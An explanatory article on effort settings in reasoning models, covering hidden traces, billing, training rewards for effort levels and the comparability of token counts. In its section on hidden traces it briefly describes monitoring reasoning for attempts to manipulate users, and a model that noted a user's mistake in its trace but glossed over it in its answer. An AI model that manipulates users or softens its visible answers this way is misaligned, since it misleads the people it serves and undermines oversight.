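# Reasoning effort settings in commercial AI models and the comparison of reasoning token counts across experiments

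## Reasoning models, hidden reasoning and the effort setting

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before giving a final answer. Commercial reasoning models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, have an effort setting with named levels (for example, low, medium and high) that influences how much reasoning the model writes. Providers hide most of this reasoning from users but report its length in tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. Researchers use these token counts to measure how much work a problem required, but counts from different experiments are difficult to compare.

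Suppose two studies give similar logic puzzles to commercial reasoning models. One reports a mean of 2,000 reasoning tokens per puzzle and the other 6,000, and neither states an effort setting. The larger number might mean more thinking, but one team could have run its model at high effort and the other at low, perhaps without either team knowing it. One model could also be wordier, or could split the same text into more tokens. More reasoning is also not necessarily better reasoning. In *OckBench* (2025), a benchmark of how efficiently models use tokens, the small model Qwen3.5-9B averaged 116,200 tokens per problem and got 21.5% of the problems right, while the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B averaged 26,200 tokens and got 67.5% right.

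### Tokens and reasoning traces

A token is often a word or part of one. The tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, differs between models, so a long word might be one token for one model and three for another. The token counts could therefore differ even if two models wrote the same paragraph.

A language model generates text one token at a time. On each pass, it takes in all the tokens so far, x₁ to xₜ, and computes a probability for every possible next token, P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ). The software running the model picks one token using these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. In this basic scheme, every generated token takes one more pass through the model, which is why people treat a token count as a measure of computation.

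The loop also helps to explain why writing out reasoning improves answers. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes the passes as separate, stateless cycles, with the tokens carrying the state from one to the next. (In practice the software stores some intermediate results to save time, but it could recompute them from the tokens.) A model that writes 300 tokens before its answer has had 300 extra passes, each of which could build on the earlier ones. The same paper distinguishes reasoning tokens from reasoning text, which is what a person sees when reading those tokens as English. Experiments have found that the text is not a faithful explanation of how the model reached its answer, so a count of reasoning tokens should not be read as a number of steps in an argument.

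OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1, the first commercial model to use this approach. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, and reported that the model learned to correct its own mistakes and to try another approach when the current one failed. Accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent reasoning on each question. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) trace the development of these models from o1 to DeepSeek-R1, which brought the same ability to models whose parameters anyone can download, and to Qwen3, which lets users turn reasoning on and off.

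A model's reasoning trace is the full text of its reasoning. With an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, a researcher can read the trace and count its tokens directly. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) counts the tokens between the markers that open and close the reasoning in OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models. Most commercial providers withhold the trace and return either a shortened version, called a reasoning summary, or nothing.

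### One request, from prompt to bill

*Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, gives an example request that asks Claude Opus 5.5 for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The request sets an output cap of 16,000 tokens, which is a hard limit on everything the model may generate, and asks for a reasoning summary. It doesn't specify an effort level, so the model uses its default, medium.

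The model then reasons out of the user's sight. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes the effort setting as only "soft guidance", and the model may skip the reasoning altogether on an easy question. For the divisor question, it uses Euclid's algorithm. The returned summary has a line for each division (1071 is twice 462 plus 147, and so on) and ends with the answer, 21. According to Anthropic, a different model writes this summary. If the request had not asked for a summary, the reasoning field would have been empty. Either way, the response contains the full trace in encrypted form, which the developer can send back in later turns but cannot read.

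After the reasoning comes the visible answer, and with it the usage record, the token counts that a provider returns with each response. A specimen record in Anthropic's documentation lists:

- 25 input tokens, which is the length of the request
- 348 output tokens, which is everything the model generated
- 312 reasoning tokens, as a part of those 348

The visible answer used about 36 tokens, and reasoning made up 90% of the output. The 312 reasoning tokens were counted from the original trace, not the summary, so a user who counts the tokens shown on screen will get a different number. Other providers return similar records under different field names.

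Users pay for all of the hidden reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for that model, which came out in June 2026. At these rates the specimen request costs about 1.8 cents, including 1.6 cents for hidden reasoning. The charge is the same whether or not the user asks for a summary. OpenAI also charges for reasoning tokens as output, and says a request typically uses between a few hundred and tens of thousands of them. If the model reaches the output cap while it is still reasoning, the user pays for a response with no visible answer. Google also charges for the full reasoning, although its interface returns only a summary.

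In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) describe reasoning effort as a "credence good", the economics term for a service, such as car repair, whose buyer can't judge how much of it was necessary even after seeing the result. Users who get a correct answer at high effort can't tell whether low effort would have produced it too, and few will pay for a second run to find out. On tasks that a model solved at every effort level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

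### Why providers hide the trace

When OpenAI announced o1, it explained why it hid the model's reasoning from users. The main reason concerned safety. The company hoped to monitor the reasoning for signs of trouble, such as attempts to manipulate the user. This monitoring only works if the model can write its reasoning freely, so OpenAI did not want to train the trace to comply with its policies or to please users. A trace without that training may contain things the company would not want to show the public, so OpenAI hid it. OpenAI also cited user experience and competitive advantage, and acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages.

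Simon Willison, a software developer who builds on OpenAI's models, took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies to train their models on its traces. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, he was unhappy with the decision. His reading looks right in hindsight, since providers now speak openly about distillation, the training of one model on the output of another. OpenAI describes some of its restrictions on reusing hidden reasoning between models and accounts as safeguards against distillation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says that the company encrypts the reasoning to prevent distillation, and that a system trained on Claude's reasoning could pick up Claude's abilities without its safeguards against misuse, such as help with cyberattacks. Google forbids unauthorised distillation from its Gemini models in its terms of service, and says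 that it typically summarises traces before users see them.

Google staff have also given a simpler reason for hiding reasoning traces. In 2025 the company replaced full traces with summaries in AI Studio, its tool for developers, and developers objected in *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's forum. Several had used the traces to find out where a prompt had gone wrong. One wrote that the model sometimes pointed out the user's mistake in the trace but glossed over it in the polite final answer. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* identifies the Google employee who replied as Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind. Kilpatrick said that very few users of the consumer app read the traces and that the app was better without them, but he agreed that developers had good uses for the full text.

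Of these reasons, distillation probably best explains why providers hide the reasoning text but report its length. A competitor can train a model on a reasoning trace but can do very little with a token count. This is awkward for researchers outside the company, who get only the count and cannot inspect the text it measures.

### Three uses of a count

Researchers use the reasoning token count to measure cost, the difficulty of an item, or the amount of computation. Each use rests on different assumptions, but researchers often switch between them within a paper without saying so.

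Cost needs the fewest. If the provider bills by the token, the count times the price is what the user paid for the reasoning. Wani and colleagues define a "reasoning cost share", the cost of the reasoning tokens divided by the cost of the whole request. For the specimen record above, at Claude Fable 5's prices, this comes to

(312 × 50) / (25 × 10 + 348 × 50) = 15,600 / 17,650 ≈ 0.88.

In the models and benchmarks they analysed, reasoning often dominated the cost of a request. Using reasoning token counts to compare costs assumes that the count matches the bill and that reasoning is the main expense. The second assumption can fail when a model works as an agent, calling tools over many steps, because the model rereads the growing history at every step and the user pays for that as input. In one comparison by Sun and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna cost 4.58 times as much with reasoning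 switched off as it did at low effort, and averaged 21.5 calls per task instead of 5.4. A study that looked only at reasoning tokens would have wrongly concluded that switching reasoning off was cheaper.

Using the count to measure difficulty requires a bigger assumption, which is that a model writes more on harder items and that the extra length comes from the item rather than the model's habits or settings. There is decent evidence that models write more on harder items. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that mixes several kinds of thinking in each task, found that total tokens per item, averaged over all the models and settings that attempted it, rose steadily with the item's calibrated difficulty. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared reasoning tokens per item with the time people took on the same items, and found a correlation after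 correcting for question length.

*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) objects to using the average length of a trace as a measure of difficulty. Length also depends on wordiness and on how the software samples tokens, so it does not isolate the reasoning a correct answer requires. A model may reach the right answer early and keep writing. The paper instead measures difficulty by the length of the shortest opening part of the trace from which the model can already answer correctly. This method requires the trace itself, not just a token count.

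*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) shows where the assumption holds and where it fails. On its puzzles, mean output rose with difficulty, from between 4,000 and 11,000 tokens at the easiest level to between 20,000 and 61,000 at the hardest. But output also depended on the model. Of the models tested, Kimi K2 consistently wrote the most, while GPT-5 was the most accurate at every level and wrote the least for the accuracy it achieved. It is therefore much safer to use token counts to compare two puzzles within one model than to compare two models, and the two studies at the start of this section may well have used different models.

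Difficulty also has to mean difficulty for the model. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (2026) ranked logic problems by how much work a conventional solver had to do, and found that the models' token counts did not follow that ranking.

Measuring computation is the most demanding use of token counts. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) proposes that a model which allocates its reasoning efficiently should use an amount of computation C(x) proportional to the complexity κ(x) of the question x, or C(x) ∝ κ(x). Testing such a law with token counts requires assuming that each token represents roughly the same amount of arithmetic and that the count omits no relevant work. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* calls the token count a coarse proxy for computation and uses it because it is the standard measure in this literature. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* treats the provider's count as a rough measure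 of spending and does not claim that it tracks what happens inside the model. A pass through a large model generally takes far more arithmetic than a pass through a small one, so if the study with 6,000 tokens per puzzle used a small model and the study with 2,000 used a large one, the longer reasoning may have taken less computation.

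## How an effort setting changes what the model writes

A user can influence the length of a model's reasoning with an effort level, a thinking budget or an output cap, though few models accept all three. Only the output cap is a guaranteed limit.

| Control | What the user sends | What happens | What the user can rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort level | A word, such as "low" or "high" | The model tends to reason more at higher levels, because its developer trained it to | No particular token count |
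| Thinking budget | A number of reasoning tokens | In some systems the model aims for the number; in others the software stops the reasoning there | A maximum, but only if the software enforces it |
| Output cap | A number of tokens for reasoning and answer together | The software stops all generation at that number | The total never exceeds the cap |

The output cap applies whatever the model does, so it can cut a response off in the middle of a sentence. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) tested tight caps on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, using the 1,319 grade-school maths problems of the GSM8K benchmark. At a cap of 256 tokens, 98.6% of the responses with reasoning switched on hit the limit, and the model scored 18.0%. With reasoning switched off, it scored 87.5%. The few reasoning responses that finished within the cap were all correct, so most of the lost marks came from the cut rather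 than bad reasoning. A tight cap limits the token count without making the model reason more concisely. OpenAI recommends leaving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and the answer when first trying its models.

Providers don't guarantee that an effort level will produce a set amount of reasoning. Anthropic's documentation page *Effort* calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". OpenAI says that the setting "guides the model". Google's lowest level, "minimal", is equivalent to turning reasoning off for most requests, but Google warns that the model may still reason a little on complex tasks.

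### From token budgets to named levels

Anthropic and Google both used to have users set a number of reasoning tokens. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes the older system, in which the user sets a budget of at least 1,024 tokens. The budget is a target, and Claude may stop well before reaching it. Google introduced a similar setting with its Gemini 2.5 models, and the Pro version accepts anything from 128 to 32,768 tokens. Google says the model might overshoot or undershoot the number, depending on the prompt. Researchers who asked for 8,000 tokens therefore still had to check how many the model used.

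Anthropic moved from budgets to named effort levels over several models. Claude Opus 4.5 accepts both. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that with Opus 4.6, developers no longer had to set a budget and could choose between four levels: low, medium, high and max. Opus 4.6 still accepts budgets, although Anthropic discourages them. From Opus 4.7 onwards, a request with a budget returns an error. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* explains that removing the fixed budget lets the model answer simple queries quickly and use its tokens on the steps that benefit from them.

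Google made the same change with Gemini 3. It still accepts the old budgets so existing programs keep working, but warns that using one with Gemini 3 Pro may give "unexpected performance". OpenAI also uses named levels: none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh (extra-high) and max. Some of its models support only a few of them.

The change suits developers whose requests vary in difficulty, but it is less convenient for researchers because an effort level has no unit. Anthropic says that it calibrated the levels of Claude Sonnet 5.5 differently from those of Sonnet 5, so the same level name produces a different amount of reasoning on the two models. It also says that Opus 4.7 follows the levels more strictly than Opus 4.6 did, especially at low and medium.

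Two effort names can stand for the same setting. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that work with company data, reports that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash treat medium as high, GLM 5.3 Flash treats both low and medium as high, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max treat extra-high as high. A researcher who compared medium with high on Kimi K3 would be running the same condition twice, and any difference in the token counts would be noise.

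### How the level reaches the model

The effort level is part of the text that the model reads, and changing it leaves the model's parameters the same. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes open-weight models whose level is set by a phrase such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the user's message. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a similar line with a number from 1 to 100. DeepSeek's paying users don't see that number and instead choose between low, high and max, which stand for 50, 75 and 100.

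Anthropic says it writes the effort value into Claude's prompt, which users can't see in full. Usage records provide indirect evidence of this. Anthropic's servers can cache their work on the opening part of a prompt and reuse it when the next request begins with exactly the same text, and the usage record reports how many tokens came from the cache. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a script asks three questions about the opening chapters of a novel. The second request reads 3,546 tokens from the cache. The third changes the effort from high to medium and reads none, so the server has to process the novel again. This is what one would expect if the effort value were part of the prompt. Changing a thinking budget from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens has the same effect on an older Claude model.

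Changing the effort setting therefore also changes the prompt. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), which studies how reasoning alters the way models interpret "some" and "or", treats the gpt-oss effort levels as different modes of the model rather than different amounts of reasoning, because the system prompt changes too. It bases its claims about the amount of reasoning on experiments that cut the reasoning off at different lengths and change nothing else. This seems like the right standard, though nobody can apply it to a model whose reasoning is hidden.

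An effort setting may also fail to reach the model when a request goes through an intermediary. OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through a single interface, ignored its own reasoning-effort setting for Claude 4.6 and newer models until 22 June 2026, according to its *Claude 4.6 Migration Guide*. A researcher who requested low effort for one of these models through OpenRouter in May 2026 would have got the model's default effort, unless they had also used "verbosity", a separate setting that did change the effort.

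### How training gives the level its effect

An effort instruction in the prompt has little effect if the model has not learned to follow it. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 budgets of between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, told it to finish within 100 tokens of the budget, and asked it to take the budget very seriously. The model did not keep to the budgets, and its accuracy did not correlate with them.

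Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model to follow such an instruction. They took a small open-weight reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and added a sentence to each maths problem: "Think for N tokens", with N drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. They then used reinforcement learning with the reward

r = 1[correct] − α · |N − n|,

where 1[correct] is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is the number of tokens the model wrote, and α = 0.0003 sets how much the length matters.

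Suppose the model writes two correct answers to the same problem, one with 1,200 tokens and the other with 3,000. Their rewards depend on the number in the prompt:

| Prompt asks for | Reward for the 1,200-token answer | Reward for the 3,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 1 − 0.0003 × 200 = 0.94 | 1 − 0.0003 × 2,000 = 0.40 |
| 3,000 tokens | 1 − 0.0003 × 1,800 = 0.46 | 1 − 0.0003 × 0 = 1.00 |

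The training method compares several answers to the same prompt and makes the better-than-average ones more likely. It favors the shorter answer when the target is 1,000 tokens and the longer one when the target is 3,000. After 700 training steps, the model had learned to connect the number in the prompt with the length of its answer. Correctness still mattered more than length in nearly all cases, because a wrong answer of exactly the requested length earns 0, and a correct answer earns less than 0 only if it misses the target by more than 3,333 tokens.

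On maths problems, the resulting model came within about 3% of the requested length on average. On science, law-school admission and general-knowledge questions, which it had not trained on, the error was 20–40%. These figures compare the average length with the target, so answers that were too long and too short could partly cancel out.

Aggarwal and Welleck also trained a version that treats N as a maximum. A wrong answer gets no reward. A correct answer gets a larger reward the shorter it is, up to 1, with 0.5 at exactly N tokens. This encourages the model to stop early on easy problems. At least one company has used both rewards. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 300 training steps with the exact-length reward, then about 100 with the maximum-length reward, using budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

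DeepSeek's recipe for V4.1-Flash has no target length. During training, the model wrote several answers to each problem at each of several effort values b. From the reward for an answer with ℓ reasoning tokens, DeepSeek subtracted

min{C, k(b) · ℓ / L}, with k(b) = k₀ · exp(−(b − b_min) / τ).

Here L is a reference length, C is the largest possible deduction, and b_min is the lowest effort value used in training. The factor k(b) is in effect a penalty per token, and it falls as the effort value rises, at a rate that depends on τ. If τ were 25, for example, the penalty per reasoning token at max effort (b = 100) would be e⁻² ≈ 0.14 times the penalty at low effort (b = 50). DeepSeek compared answers only with others at the same effort value.

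This gives the number a different meaning from the one in L1. An effort value of 75 sets the penalty for each token rather than directly setting the length, so the reward favours longer reasoning only where the extra text makes a correct answer sufficiently more likely. A model trained this way would probably write a lot on some problems and very little on others at the same setting.

The developers of closed models such as Claude, Gemini and GPT-6 have not disclosed how they trained the models' effort levels. Writing on behalf of Anthropic, Hallie (2026) says in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* that the company trained Claude to behave appropriately at each level, but does not describe the reward. Even for gpt-oss, OpenAI says only that it trained the models to support three levels and that a higher level increases the average length of the reasoning. DeepSeek's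 formula is good evidence of how one company built an effort setting for a commercial product. Other companies may well use something similar, but that is a guess.

### Stopping the model by force

With an open-weight model, a researcher can also control the length of the reasoning without any special training. Reasoning models write a marker when they finish reasoning and begin the answer. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this marker in a method called budget forcing. To shorten the reasoning, the software inserts the marker once the model has used up its token budget, and the model then gives its best answer so far. To lengthen it, the software blocks the marker and adds the word "Wait", and the model continues reasoning. In one example, the model first counted two r's in "raspberry", then recounted after the added "Wait" and found the third.

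Enforcing a token limit worked much better than stating one in the prompt. When Muennighoff and colleagues tried the prompt, the model stayed within the limit in only two of five test runs, and they concluded that it could not reliably count tokens even after training. They also tried limiting the number of reasoning steps, with each step meant to take about 100 tokens. When the model was allowed fewer steps, it wrote longer ones, so the total number of tokens hardly changed.

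Forced continuation raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, a gain of only two problems on a 30-problem exam. The improvement levelled off after six forced continuations, and blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

The Qwen3 models let the user set a thinking budget. When the reasoning reaches that length, the software stops it and inserts a sentence telling the model to answer now. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers did not explicitly train the model to answer from unfinished reasoning. This ability emerged after they taught it to answer both with and without reasoning. The inserted sentence mentions limited time, which might affect the answer, so *Entertain, then Cancel* ran a second version that inserted only the marker that closes the reasoning.

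A forced stop is sometimes necessary. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found that the small reasoning models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B sometimes never finished reasoning and filled all the available space. The evaluators used vLLM, a program for running language models, to force every reasoning model to stop after 32,000 tokens, a limit they describe as generous but arbitrary. Any average token count from such an experiment depends partly on that limit.

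A model that is forced to stop has written only the first part of a long argument, while a model trained on effort levels can write a short one from the start. In *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a benchmark of image and video tasks, the model writes one trace of up to 2,048 tokens per question without knowing its budget, and smaller budgets cut that same trace earlier. Aggarwal and Welleck compared the two approaches on closely related models. With 512 or 1,024 tokens, L1, their trained model, scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than budget forcing. They attribute the gap partly to budget forcing cutting the model off mid-reasoning.

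A model can be run without reasoning either by switching reasoning off or by leaving it on and supplying an empty trace. *S1Arena-MM* compared the two methods, and the model writes no reasoning tokens with either. The two prompts are identical for the Qwen3.5 models but differ slightly for Qwen3.8-27B and some of Google's open-weight Gemma models. For those models, accuracy was 2.0 to 6.4 points lower with the empty trace.

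None of this is possible with the hidden reasoning of Claude or GPT-6. The closest substitute is the output cap, which cuts off the answer as well.

### Why one level gives very different counts

In adaptive reasoning, the model determines for each request whether to reason and for how long. Anthropic describes how the effort level shifts this:

- At xhigh and max, Claude always reasons.
- At high, it almost always does.
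- At medium, it may skip reasoning on simple queries.
- At low, it skips reasoning on simple tasks and keeps it short elsewhere.

Claude may skip reasoning at any effort level, even the highest, when a request only returns the result of a tool. OpenAI says its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones at every effort level, and Google calls the same behaviour "dynamic thinking".

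A single level can therefore produce a count of zero on one item and thousands on the next. *BiasTrace* (2026), a study of social bias in reasoning models, ran gpt-oss-120b at low effort and found a mean of 24 reasoning tokens per question and a median of 0. At least half of the responses contained no reasoning, and almost none had a count near the mean. At medium effort the mean was 86 tokens. A mean can rise because the model reasons for longer or because it reasons more often, and a researcher who reports only the mean can't distinguish the two.

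This also complicates repeating older experiments. With a fixed budget, Claude reasoned on every request. Anthropic warns developers who move to adaptive reasoning that the newer models may skip reasoning on easy inputs at lower effort levels. If someone repeats a 2025 experiment on a current model, some of the difference in token counts could come from inputs where the model skipped reasoning.

The wording of the prompt also affects how much the model reasons. Anthropic says that adding "Please think hard before responding" encourages Claude to reason and that "Answer directly without deliberating" suppresses reasoning. It warns that the effect can depend on the exact phrase. Two experiments with the same model, puzzles and effort level could get different reasoning token counts because one prompt asked for a careful solution and the other for a quick answer.

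Users often can't turn reasoning off, even though the model may skip it on its own. GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests with effort set to none, and Claude Opus 5.5 rejects requests to turn reasoning off. To get a condition with no reasoning on these models, a researcher has to use the lowest effort level and check the usage record of every response.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models also have a "pro" mode, which can raise the token count. It performs more work on each request, and OpenAI bills for all of it. The mode is independent of the effort level, so two runs at medium effort can differ greatly in tokens if only one used pro.

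### Effects on tool calls and answers

Anthropic says effort affects every token Claude generates, including tool calls and the visible answer. When Claude works as an agent at lower effort, it makes fewer tool calls, often combining several operations in one, and writes shorter messages. At higher effort, it may explain its plan first, call more tools and write a more detailed summary at the end. Hallie gives examples from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. At higher effort, Claude reads more files, runs more tests and gets further through a task before checking in with the user. At lower effort, it is more likely to ask the user for missing information than to use tokens finding it.

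The effect of effort on the visible answer depends on the model. Anthropic says in its general description that effort affects text responses. In its advice for particular models, however, it says that changing the effort does not reliably shorten answers on Claude Opus 5 and barely changes their length on Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic tells users of both models to ask for shorter answers in the prompt instead.

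These side effects make it hard to tell what caused an improvement. Suppose an agent fails to fix a software bug at low effort but succeeds at high effort, using three times as many reasoning tokens. The longer reasoning may have helped, but the agent may also have opened a file it skipped the first time. That file would have given it new information and more to reason about, raising the token count. The researcher would need the record of tool calls to distinguish between these explanations.

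Logic puzzles without tools avoid most of this problem. The model has nothing to look up, so a higher effort level mainly changes its reasoning and perhaps the length of its answer. With a closed model, outside researchers can't get much closer than this to changing only the amount of reasoning. They can get closer with an open-weight model. *Entertain, then Cancel* stopped the reasoning at lengths from 64 to 2,048 tokens while keeping the parameters and prompt template fixed.

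## How much effort settings change token counts and scores

In *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity*, Estermann and Wattenhofer (2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini at low, medium and high effort on a logic puzzle called Tents. The puzzle is a grid with trees in some squares. The solver must place a tent next to each tree so that no two tents touch, even diagonally, and each row and column contains the number of tents given at its edge. The rules are the same for any grid size, so the researchers could make the puzzle harder just by using a bigger grid.

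On the puzzles that o3-mini solved, its token count rose roughly linearly with the number of squares, and more steeply at higher effort. The gap in token count between two effort levels therefore widens as the puzzles grow, so a gap measured on small puzzles will understate the gap on large ones. High effort also let the model solve larger puzzles, up to 10 by 10, but it used extra tokens on small puzzles that the model could already solve at lower effort.

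None of the four models in the study solved a grid of more than 100 squares. The token count for o3-mini peaked around that size and fell on larger grids. Estermann and Wattenhofer suggest a "frustration" effect, though they saw it only in o3-mini. Token counts can therefore mislead as a measure of difficulty, because a puzzle far beyond the model's ability can get a lower count than one it can just about solve. The plots for each effort level include only successful attempts, so the three lines describe somewhat different sets of puzzles. For example, a large puzzle that o3-mini solved only at high effort appears only in the high-effort line.

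### How far the counts move

The ratio of token counts between one effort level and the next is not fixed. On easy questions, the ratio can be large while the difference in tokens is tiny. On the 31,372 multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes in *BiasTrace*, gpt-oss-120b used a mean of 24 reasoning tokens at low effort and 86 at medium. That is 3.6 times as many, but a difference of only 62 tokens, or a few sentences.

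Those few sentences still seem to have affected the answers. Medium effort produced fewer wrong answers that matched a stereotype. The share of traces that acknowledged a risk of bias also rose from 1.5% to 7.1%, but part of that rise must be because some low-effort responses had no trace and so couldn't acknowledge one.

On harder questions, the ratio between effort settings can be smaller and the number of extra tokens much larger. In Wani and colleagues' study of GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, reasoning made up 76.7% of the cost at high effort and 85.5% at xhigh. If everything else in the request cost the same at both levels, reasoning went from about 3.3 times the cost of the rest (0.767/0.233) to about 5.9 times (0.855/0.145), so the model wrote about 1.8 times as much reasoning. They found that such increases often improved accuracy only slightly.

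When a model works as an agent, raising the effort setting can mainly increase usage outside the reasoning. Sun and colleagues compared costs on software tasks that GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, solved at every effort level. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects, raising effort from low to xhigh multiplied the average cost by about 4.5. The number of model calls per task nearly doubled, from 14.7 to 28.4, and the charge for input tokens rose from $0.17 to $0.60.

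Changing the effort setting sometimes barely affects total token use. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that must navigate a set of tools, ran Gemini 3.1 Pro at several effort levels. In the basic version, its token use stayed between 1,580 and 1,686, while the share of episodes it completed rose from 55% to 100%. More reasoning led to fewer failed searches, which probably saved about as many tokens as the reasoning used. In one comparison, Claude Sonnet 5 used more tokens per solved task at low effort (13,274) than at medium (9,741) or high (11,652).

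### Reasoning better or stopping sooner

A model could write less at low effort because it reasons more efficiently and finds the answer sooner, or because it reasons in much the same way but stops earlier. Comparing final scores with final lengths can't distinguish these explanations. *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026) describes an experiment that can, at least for open-weight models.

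They ran gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort on GPQA Diamond and on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Each question got three runs at each level. The comparison of low with high effort then worked as follows:

1. They noted the length L at which the low-effort run stopped reasoning, for example 300 tokens.
2. They cut the high-effort trace for the same question after L tokens. If it had already finished by then, they kept all of it.
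3. They gave each piece of reasoning back to the model with the same medium-effort prompt, and took the answer option to which the model gave the highest probability.

The result for one question is

D = Y_low(L) − Y_high(L),

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Averaging D over all questions and runs gives the advantage of low effort at the length it chose for itself. Carlon and colleagues did the same for medium effort, which made eight comparisons across the two models and two benchmarks.

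Lower effort scored higher in all eight comparisons, by 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points. The range was almost the same (15.5 to 25.9) when the model wrote out an answer instead of having it read from the probabilities. The lead was larger on a set of open-ended maths problems, at 33.5 to 42.0 points, but each problem was run only once.

This sounds like strong evidence that lower effort makes the model reason more efficiently, but the lower-effort run chose the finishing line. It stopped when it was ready to answer, and the high-effort run usually had to answer in the middle of an argument. Carlon and colleagues therefore made a second comparison in which they checked every run at 512 tokens. Lower effort still led, by 2.8 to 19.0 points. They then split the pairs of runs according to which had finished:

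| State of the two runs at 512 tokens | Contribution to lower effort's lead, in points |
|---|---|
| Lower effort finished, high effort still reasoning | +3.4 to +15.8 |
| Both still reasoning | −1.0 to +3.2 |
| Both finished | −1.5 to +0.1 |

Most of the lower-effort runs' lead in accuracy came from pairs in which only the lower-effort run had finished. Where both runs were still reasoning, the difference in accuracy was small enough to be chance in all eight comparisons, so there is little evidence that 512 tokens of unfinished reasoning lead to more accurate answers at low effort than at high effort. Lower effort reduces the token count mostly by making the model stop earlier.

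The effort level has some effect on the text itself. A classifier identified the level from the first 64 tokens of a trace with an accuracy of 0.70, so a low-effort trace is not just a high-effort trace cut short.

High effort can still be more accurate when the model is allowed to finish, so the better level depends on the experiment's output cap. A tight cap favours low effort for the same reason that it favoured switching reasoning off in the test of Qwen3-8B described earlier. Two studies could rank the same two levels in opposite orders because one capped output at 1,000 tokens and the other at 50,000.

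Lower effort also often left the model extremely sure of its wrong answers, a problem that accuracy doesn't measure. After completed lower-effort reasoning, the model gave the correct option a probability below 1 in 10,000 in 20.9% to 36.0% of all cases, compared with 0.2% to 11.7% after high-effort reasoning cut off at the same length. The unfinished high-effort reasoning did better in all eight comparisons under log loss, a score that heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

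### When more effort raises the score

On hard questions that a model answers in a single response, more effort generally helps, and most of the gain comes at the lower end of the scale. Sun and colleagues gave eight models the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME ten times at each level. The percentages of correct answers for five of them were:

| Model | none | low | medium | high | xhigh | max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
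| GPT-5.6-luna | 25.3 | 75.7 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 96.7 | – |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 55.3 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.7 | 72.3 | 86.3 | 96.7 | 97.3 | – |
| Kimi K3 | – | 65.7 | – | 89.0 | – | 90.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.0 | 96.3 | – | 97.3 | – | 95.3 |

GPT-5.6-luna gained 19 points between low and high effort, then only 2 more at xhigh. GPT-5.6-sol was already near the ceiling at low effort, so this exam is a poor measure of what its higher levels add. Claude Sonnet 5 scored better with reasoning off than at low effort, both on this exam and on GPQA Diamond (81.8% against 78.8%). The uncertainty ranges overlap, but it would be unwise to assume that low effort always beats no reasoning.

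Agents' scores rise much less consistently with effort. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76.4% at both low and medium, 85.4% at high and 82.0% at xhigh. Kimi K3 went from 77.5% at low to 80.9% at high, then down to 73.0% at max. Sun and colleagues ran each task only once per level, and a score on 89 tasks is uncertain by 8 or 9 points either way, so none of these drops shows that the higher level is worse.

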